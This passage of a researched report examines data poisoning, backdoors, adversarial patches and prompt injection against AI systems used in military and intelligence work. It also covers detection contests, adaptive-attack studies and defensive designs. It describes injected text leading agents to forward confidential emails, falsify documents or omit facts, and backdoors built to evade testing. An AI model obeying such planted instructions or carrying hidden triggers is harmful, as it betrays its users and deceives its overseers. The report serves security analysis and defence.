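The comparison is rough, because the low figure comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, and the researchers did not test the natural trigger with a small amount of poisoned data. All their models were trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data rose and fell together. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two matters for harmful behaviour.

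*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 2025 result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

### Getting the documents into a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a developer's training data, not by the number of documents, so it expects the finding to help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic was defending its own decision to publish, but the argument is reasonable because developers discard much of the text they collect from the web.

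Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Earlier work had mostly looked at well-known sources such as Wikipedia and ignored developers' filtering. Graf and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much planted content survives collection and filtering, and concluded that an attacker could poison training data through websites' public discussion areas. An attacker could therefore get material in without access to a developer's systems, though the developer's filters would affect how much of it remained.

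None of these experiments involved protected military data, and posts on the web would not affect such data. Maven's language models are more exposed because they come from commercial companies. If a backdoor can survive a company's later training, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the military could receive it with the finished product. Further training on clean military data might weaken the backdoor, as continued clean training slowly weakened the German-language backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

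### The TrojAI contests

A military that buys a finished model needs a way to check it for backdoors without seeing the training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of contests in which evaluators trained clean and backdoored models and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The final tests used models that the teams had never seen.

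The contests began with image classification in 2020 and moved on to text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents and cybersecurity tools. Large language models followed in 2024. The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

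The programme scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. In the contests for which the report lists trigger inversion results, scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. The best team usually scored above 0.9, including 0.96 and 0.93 in two object-detection rounds, but the best listed score for models that identify malicious network traffic was 0.71.

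Two teams achieved a perfect score of 1.00 with this method on language models, yet the same report calls such models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The results and the warning differ partly because the contest was easier than real life. Its backdoors had to work more than 95 percent of the time, and the programme did not cover models above about seven billion parameters.

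Evaluators later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tested them on language models whose backdoors worked less often. Performance varied, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The test included only 12 such models, so the exact scores are uncertain. In an earlier contest on question answering, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to most detectors. The language-model result is still worrying, because an attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor in a system with 100,000 users.

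Detectors also tended to become too closely tuned to the models in each contest, so a good score did not guarantee success on a new kind of model. False alarms also came from what the report calls "natural" trojans, which are false shortcuts that a clean model may learn in training, such as associating cows with grass. Finding these flaws is still useful to a buyer, because an attacker can exploit them.

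An owner who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model because replacing it is expensive. The programme developed methods that weakened backdoors while preserving most of a model's abilities, but the report concludes that removing backdoors completely is still an unsolved problem. It recommends combining several safeguards, including checks on a model's provenance, and continuing to monitor the model in use.

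### Why an unknown trigger is hard to find

Testers can't find a trigger by trying every possible input, because there are far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years.

Images allow a more efficient search. A program can change each pixel slightly, check whether the model moves towards a suspicious answer, and continue in that direction. Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words, and a phrase that is almost right may have no visible effect. An image classifier also has a limited list of answers to check, whereas a language model can write almost anything, so the tester doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

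A Purdue University team in TrojAI avoided part of this problem by searching for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Its detector averaged 0.98 in the team's own tests, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. The approach works well when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, but it would probably be less effective against one that made summaries of drone footage leave out certain vehicles, because the wording would differ each time.

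A detector can also find clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested two backdoored models that other researchers had released. The method found text related in meaning to each trigger, but none of that text activated the backdoor. Such clues could help an auditor decide what to investigate, but they would not prove that the model was dangerous.

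In theory, some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest developer could build one using a digital signature scheme, a method for verifying who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but forging one without the secret key would take an impractical amount of computing. Similarly, the developer can activate the backdoor at will, but a tester who can only run the model cannot feasibly detect it. For some kinds of model, the paper extends this result to testers who can also inspect the parameters.

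The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to a developer who controls the training, not to a stranger who posts text online. TrojAI's results show that some backdoors can be detected. But the proof does mean that no test can certify every finished model as clean, so a buyer also has to consider who trained it.

### Image recognition from the air

An attacker can also fool an image-recognition model without poisoning it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model miss or misidentify an object. It requires no access to the training data, but someone has to put it on or near the object. In an early study, patches reduced the performance of a model that detects objects from the air by 47 percent, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022).

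Many researchers tested patches only by adding them to image files. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) notes that several earlier studies of aerial images had not checked whether their patches worked in the physical world. A printed patch has to work despite shadows, dust, changing angles and the limited detail of photographs taken from high above.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), an early exception, tested patches on a model that detects cars from the air and concluded that such attacks are "a realistic threat". The patches' effect varied with lighting, weather, season and distance to the camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared several ways of placing patches on and around vehicles. The placement that worked best on a computer did not work best in real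 aerial photographs, so an attacker would need to test a patch outdoors before relying on it.

Backdoors in these models are a different problem because the attacker has to change how the model learns. *AutoDetect* (2025), which studies poisoning in military object detection, notes that most previous work concerned models that only classify an image. A model in a targeting system must also locate each object, so methods that fool a classifier may not work on it. An attack that made the model miss every tank would show up in testing, so the attacker would want the model to fail only when a trigger is present.

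*BadDet+* (2026) found that earlier backdoor attacks on object detection had limited practical effect and remained unreliable even when the share of poisoned images was greatly increased. The paper presents a more effective attack, but its finding that poisoned data alone was not enough suggests that an attacker might need some control over training. A supplier or insider would have that control, unlike an outsider who had only slipped false images into a dataset.

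### From the laboratory to the battlefield

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) doubted that such attacks were much use in war, although academic papers seemed to imply that most of the Pentagon's AI was in constant danger. They examined attacks meant to hide objects and judged many of them impractical, because the attacker would need to know too much about the model and would have no realistic way to carry out the attack. They noted that established methods that don't target the algorithm can be cheaper. For example, a military can hide a truck under a camouflage net, which also works against human analysts.

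Two later publications broadly support RAND's view. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks described in academic papers may fail in practice, and that an attacker with access to the computers often has easier options. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on how the US Air Force tests AI, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

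The RAND argument is stronger for adversarial patches than for backdoors planted by a supplier. A supplier already knows the model and routinely delivers new versions, so it largely avoids RAND's two main obstacles. Much of RAND's argument still holds after the 2026 aerial test, since a patch that works in a controlled outdoor test may fail against a different model or sensor.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in its description of a programme called SABER that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA reports that Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says there is no well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for such weaknesses.

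SABER is meant to create a team that attacks the US military's own systems to find their flaws. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the plans include four exercises over nine months, with repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. The team must consider several sensors, including ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This makes the testing more realistic than most academic work, because a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not hide a warm engine from a thermal one.

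### Whether poisoning is already a practical threat

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, takes a more alarmed view. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" but a practical way to contaminate the information institutions rely on. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is cheap for attackers, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. Agencies should therefore assume that some poisoning will occur and plan how to work with data they cannot fully trust.

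The primer illustrates the danger with four cases, none of which involves a targeting system. In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. The second case concerns manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of images. The third is a medical study in which small changes to the data caused errors in a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The second and third cases show what is possible, but they come from research, not enemy attacks.

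The fourth case, the Pravda Network, is the most relevant to states. The network, which the primer links to Russia, has placed manipulated content in open sources, including editions of Wikipedia. Language models may later train on this material or retrieve it in web searches. The campaign is real and could influence many models, but spreading propaganda is much easier than making a model ignore a particular missile launcher.

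Hershkovitz defines poisoning broadly, to include false material in the sources a model consults after training, and the claim that poisoning is practical is convincing under that definition. It is much less certain that a state could plant a reliable backdoor in an enemy's targeting model, since nobody has publicly shown this outside a laboratory.

Reese and colleagues also looked for real cases by running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. They found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety. The search could not cover classified models, and the detectors might have missed an unreliable backdoor.

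According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disrupted the training of AI models by altering code without permission. Few details are public, and the report doesn't say that the intern planted a backdoor. But if the account is accurate, even a junior employee may be able to damage a model without poisoning any training documents.

Timing also makes backdoors less attractive than false records in a live database. Someone who changes a database entry can choose the building and the day. An attacker must plant a backdoor long before the war and hope the model is still in use when the fighting starts. After Maven's users switched to different language models in 2026, a backdoor in the old model would have been useless. A backdoor in a widely used model could still be valuable, because it might reach many customers at once.

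### Proposals to use poisoning as a weapon

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in his Lieber Institute article that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military models. The aim would be to make the models misidentify American equipment, or to make commanders trust them less and return to slower human analysis. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would offer the best chance of success but would also be the hardest and riskiest approach.

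Conti argues that the operation could be lawful under US rules on covert action, which require the president's approval and notice to Congress. He also recommends applying the principles of the law of war from the start, for example by avoiding systems that support civilian infrastructure. These views are his own, not the Army's.

The article concedes that rivals could do the same to American systems, which rely partly on open-source, commercial and foreign data. It also acknowledges that an enemy might keep using a damaged model if the model could still destroy things. If that model then caused civilian deaths, the enemy could blame the United States, especially if it found evidence of tampering.

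The risk to civilians is probably the most serious objection. Conti wants "controlled degradation", but admits that corrupted data would only make errors more likely, not determine which errors occur. A model that has learned to overlook American vehicles might also become worse at telling a military truck from a civilian one. The attacker could test for this on a copy of the model, but would have little control over how the enemy later retrained its own model or where the enemy used it.

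## Prompt injection through collected material

Prompt injection is easier to attempt than a backdoor, which an attacker has to plant before the model's owner deploys it. Prompt injection only requires the attacker to write a message, document or web page that an intelligence service will collect and a model will later process.

There appears to be no public case of planted text misleading an intelligence or targeting system. The evidence on such attacks comes from searches of the ordinary web and from tests of commercial models, mostly on civilian tasks.

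### How a model mistakes evidence for an order

An analyst might ask a language model to summarise 40 captured letters, one of which contains a line telling any AI reader to leave out vehicles. A person would recognise the line as part of the letter and find it suspicious. The model receives the request and the letters as a single sequence of tokens and predicts each new token from the ones before it. If the planted line looks enough like an instruction, the most likely continuation may be a summary that omits vehicles.

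Software developers have solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models can't be fixed this way because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A developer can label collected material as data, but the label is only more tokens, and the model may still follow instructions in the material.

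### A misleading report or a stolen file

If a tool can only write summaries, the main danger is a misleading summary. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured a similar risk in compliance documents written by language models. Its attacks succeeded 89.7 percent of the time on average against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8 percent against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and 10.7 percent against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.

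Success also depended on the kind of attack. Attempts to override GPT-4o's task worked 30 percent of the time, while attempts to make it falsify the document worked every time. Four kinds of attack each worked against Claude Sonnet 5 in 5 percent of trials or fewer. The average success rate against it is higher than the rate for any of those four, so falsification probably worked much more often against it too. This matters because analysts would quickly notice a tool that had abandoned its task but might miss one wrong detail in a fluent report.

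An agent that can search databases or send messages could also leak files or take harmful actions. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email containing hidden text. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards a month of internal messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use such an agent.

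*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 66.2 percent of tests against GPT-5.2 in one setup and 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that redirected confidential emails to the wrong person and attacks that inserted damaging admissions into court filings each succeeded up to 88.2 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded less often against one weaker model than against the GPT models, but only because it could not take in enough text and missed some of the planted material.

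Maven has both kinds of tool. An isolated classified network would make it hard for an agent to send a file to an outsider, but it would do less to stop an agent with permission to edit records from changing one inside the network.

### Google's search of the public web

The best field evidence comes from the open web, where open-source intelligence systems like the one breached in November 2026 also get much of their material. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes how its security staff searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month.

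The search began with software that looked for phrases common in known injections. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and whether it belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

Most of the real injections did not attack anyone's data. Some were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an AI assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading.

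Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the computers of people using AI assistants. It judged the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. Most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI agents can now do more and attackers can use them to automate their own work.

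The search would have missed a lot because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and because a search for familiar phrases can overlook unusual wording. A state trying to mislead a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to use familiar phrases. It might also put the text in a private message that it expected the service to intercept, where no web search would find it.

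Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of Forcepoint, a security company. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling".

### A count of planted instructions

An independent study provides the numbers missing from Google's account. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

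More than half of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The intended targets were web crawlers, search engines, customer support agents, hiring software and general-purpose agents, and none were intelligence or targeting systems.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections, and the most common was only a request for random numbers. Shared templates may therefore result from people copying one another, which weakens Forcepoint's inference about organised tools.

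Only 236 of the injections were visible to people viewing the pages, so an analyst who opened the original page to check a strange summary would usually find nothing wrong. Many injections also last a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had one in that copy.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the planted texts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent for pages reduced to plain text, and 8 percent when small models read those pages. Plain text makes hidden instructions look like the rest of the page, so an intelligence platform that converts everything it collects to plain text could be removing useful warning signs.

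Rates were lower in the other formats partly because some models could not process such long pages at all. Commercial models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs. But in six cases across all 13 models, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

The 1.6 percent figure measures how well existing, mostly amateur injections work. It doesn't predict how well a state's injections would work, because a state could spend months refining its text against the models it expected to face.

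### Public contests

Contests give a better idea of what skilled people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded on average 29.8 percent of the time when the attacker hid instructions in outside material and 7.8 percent when the attacker typed them directly to the model.

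*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, they had to get an email assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

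Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to resistance, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, supports this. Attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4 percent against its smaller relative, GPT-5-Nano.

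An adversary can try many times, so even a 0.5 percent success rate is a risk. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63 percent of the time. The contest's participants also had advantages that a foreign spy would lack. They could see the conversation before the planted text, knew what action they wanted the agent to take, and saw how it responded. Someone who plants a letter for an enemy to capture may never learn whether a model read it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

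An adversary could still develop an attack on a commercial model and hope that it worked on a military one. In the contest, whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the contest's benchmark that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

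Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Its results should be more realistic, because the organisers of the earlier contest asked suppliers to switch off their filters.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

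Newer models are much better at resisting attacks collected in earlier contests. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, that 1.0 percent of these attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 within 15 tries. The rate was 9.2 percent for the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 percent for most others.

Such scores can become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test was 2.0 percent after 15 tries when Anthropic released the model, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8 percent. Testing conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

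Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks also doesn't measure how well it works against an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules). The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

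Two of the defences tried to help the model tell instructions from data. One marked the trusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside material. Against these defences, a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. These results fit David C's argument that labels don't create a real boundary.

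In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published the most demanding recent test, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used teams of AI agents as attackers. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers had up to 320 tries to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the number of scenarios in which they succeeded.

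| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon looked immune until the researchers used an equally capable model to attack it. A military that tests a model against this year's attackers may therefore learn little about how well it will resist next year's. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both Chinese models with public weights, failed in almost every scenario.

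The attacks succeeded more easily because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google adds around its Gemini models, and because the unwanted actions were mostly harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse. They chose harmless actions to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, rather than whether it recognises danger. In a smaller test with Google's added defences on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

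Anthropic's own results show a similar gap between old attacks and new ones. Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. It succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With filters that inspect incoming material, its success rate fell to 12.80 percent, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

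Anthropic considers this test far easier for attackers than real conditions, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Without the filters, every successful attack came from a request that a separate safeguard against misuse in hacking had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the hacking safeguard had weakened the protection against prompt injection.

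### Text in images

Planted instructions can also reach a model through a picture, if the model can read its text. The best recent evidence comes from a contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, which included attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Attackers placed text in advertisements, sidebars and other parts of the screen that an outsider might control. They succeeded in 3.13 percent of attempts overall, compared with 4.82 percent against agents that received tool results as text.

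Models varied widely around the average. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 percent of attempts in the screenshot scenarios, nearly double the rate with text. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable with screenshots, at 1.1 percent compared with 0.6 percent with text. In the September results for Fable 5.1, attacks on agents using a screen succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within 15 tries, compared with 0.3 percent for coding and zero for other tools. The stronger protections developers have built for text may not fully carry over to images.

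These results are most relevant to scanned letters, photographed documents and screenshots from captured phones. They are much less relevant to drone video, where words painted on a roof might be blurred, partly hidden or too small to read. A model that only draws boxes around vehicles also doesn't follow written instructions, so the risk would arise when a language model that accepts images interpreted the scene.

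### Whether the weakness can be removed

David C thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Google has similarly written that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

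The more hopeful view is that better models and filters can make the risk small enough to accept. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 was based on a test in which no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September tests, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios when the company's strongest safeguards were on. Without those safeguards, 2.64 percent of attempts succeeded.

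These are good results, but the September attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the attackers had not adapted them to the new safeguards. Given Nasr and colleagues' results against the 12 published defences, a zero success rate for unadapted attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined state. It is better evidence that they would stop ordinary criminals, who can move on to an easier victim.

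Even an attack that fails can be disruptive. In the INFUSE tests, only 8.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent when planted text was present. That drop might be enough for an adversary who only wanted to slow an enemy's analysts.

### Designs that limit what a model can do

If designers can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, they can still limit what happens when it follows them. David C recommends putting safeguards in ordinary software, which applies fixed rules regardless of what the planted text says. He calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on this approach. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that prevent untrusted material from controlling what an agent does next.

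For the 40 captured letters, one model could plan the steps from the analyst's request alone, such as extracting every place name and looking each one up on a map. A second model would read the letters, but it would have no tools and could return only a list of place names. Ordinary software would then carry out the plan. An instruction planted in a letter could not add a step that copied an informant's file, because the model that read it could not change the plan.

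The planted line could still make the second model leave out a place or invent one. This kind of design is therefore much better at preventing theft and unauthorised actions than at preventing a misleading report. An analyst's summary tool benefits least, since its purpose is to turn untrusted text into a summary people will believe. Comparing the summary with the original letters would help, but analysts need the tool largely because they don't have time to read every letter.

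David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to those that person would have. A company would not let a stranger search its customer database, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to search the database either.

The rule would make a model less useful to an intelligence service. A model reading an enemy officer's letter would have only the officer's privileges. Since the officer has none, the model could not check the names in the letter against the service's own files. Services want these tools largely to make such connections. A service could have a person approve each search, which would be safer but would lose much of the speed.

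David C writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system "may not be a good use case" for language models. By that test, an assistant that drafts summaries for an analyst who can consult the originals is easier to justify than one that reads captured documents and can edit a target database.

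## What past breaches say about future risk

An organisation can't judge whether a risk is tolerable without some idea of how large it is. For thefts of government staff records, enough cases are public to attempt an estimate. It helps to split the risk into four numbers:

expected harm per year = λ × N × p × h

Here λ is the number of breaches per year, N is the number of people each breach exposes, p is the chance that someone uses the data against a given person, and h is the harm to that person. Suppose a breach every ten years exposes 100,000 people, and a foreign intelligence service approaches one in 1,000 of them. That makes ten approaches a year on average. If one approach in 20 produces a spy, the breaches lead to an average of one new spy every two years.

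Public cases give a rough idea of λ and show how large N has been, although the next breach could be far larger or smaller. When the thief is an intelligence service, p and h are mostly guesses, because neither that service nor the government it spies on has much reason to publish the results of the theft.

### Estimating how often breaches happen

Since the start of 2013, two breaches, the OPM theft and the theft from the FBI's jobs website, have exposed US federal staff in sensitive roles. Two breaches in 14 years is a rate of one every seven years. The Poisson model is the simplest way to turn this rate into a forecast. It assumes that breaches happen independently and at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one breach in the next t years is then 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the average number of breaches per year. For five years, the chance is 1 − exp(−5/7), or about 51 percent.

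Any estimate of future risk based on past breaches depends heavily on what counts as a breach. The FBI has confirmed only that it is investigating claims about the jobs website, so a strict count would exclude that case. A broad count would add the separate breaches at the background-check companies USIS and KeyPoint.

| What counts | Breaches in 14 years | Chance of at least one in five years | 95 percent range |
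|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed thefts from the government | 1 | 30% | 1% to 86% |
| Confirmed and claimed thefts from the government | 2 | 51% | 8% to 92% |
| The same, plus background-check companies | 4 | 76% | 32% to 97% |

The ranges are wide because so few events can't give a precise estimate of the rate. Two breaches in 14 years would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from one every 58 years to one every two years. The ranges account only for chance, so the real uncertainty is larger.

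The estimate also depends on the starting year. Starting the count in 2013, shortly before the OPM theft, raises the rate. If the count started in 2000 and included no additional cases, the middle estimate would fall from 51 to 31 percent.

Newer cases are also hard to count. According to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026), in August 2026 the US traced break-ins across every branch of the federal government to one private Chinese company. The FBI said the company had sold stolen information to China's intelligence services. An analyst could count this as one breach or dozens, even excluding the Senate and the Federal Reserve, which the company's tools targeted but did not breach.

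### What the simple model leaves out

The count includes only breaches that someone discovered and made public. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) cites surveys suggesting that 60 to 89 percent of security incidents go unreported, but warns that the surveys were informal and their figures cannot be confirmed. Large thefts of federal records are probably harder to hide than most incidents. But if only half of them had become public, the true count would be four and the five-year chance would be 76 percent.

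Late discovery affects the estimate less. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) measured how long US business breaches took to reach one public database. For breaches added in the second half of 2012, the median delay was 49 days, but one in ten took more than 570 days. If similar delays had hidden every breach of federal staff records in the most recent 18 months, the estimate would rest on two breaches in the other 12.5 years. That would imply a 55 percent chance of another breach in the next five years, only slightly higher than the 51 percent implied by two breaches in the full 14 years.

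Breaches also tend to come in clusters, which the Poisson model doesn't allow for. Edwards and colleagues found that the number reported each day varied far more than the model predicts. This may be because breach rates differ among organisations and attackers, or because companies save their announcements for Fridays and holidays. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) also rejects the Poisson model for the times between hacking breaches. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) instead uses a model in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely, and cites evidence that such models describe data breaches better.

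The breaches of federal staff records show why this can happen. An intruder used a KeyPoint password to get into OPM, so three of the four breaches in the broad count may belong to one campaign. Clustering lowers the chance of any breach in a given five years but raises the chance that one breach will be followed by others. If the variance of the counts were twice their average, as it was for hacks early in Wheatley and colleagues' data, the chance of at least one breach in five years would fall from 51 percent to 39 percent. The months after a breach would also be riskier than usual, which is relevant at the end of 2026.

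A changing rate would make a bigger difference. If breaches had become 8 percent more frequent each year, the same two cases would imply a 76 percent chance of another within five years. At 19 percent a year, the chance would be about 95 percent. Wheatley and colleagues found that some kinds of hack were increasing at these rates, but other researchers have found no increase.

### The dispute over whether breaches are increasing

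Edwards and colleagues studied 2,253 US breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015. They concluded that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased, even when they separated malicious breaches from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. Yearly averages seemed to show growth because a few enormous breaches pulled them up.

Wheatley and colleagues used data that ran two years longer and looked only at breaches of more than 10,000 records. They agreed that large breaches overall had not become more frequent. But when they separated out attacks by outsiders, they found that the number of hacks of more than 10,000 records had grown by 8 percent a year, and the number of more than a million by 19 percent. The earlier study's category of malicious breaches also included insider breaches and payment card fraud, which could have hidden this trend.

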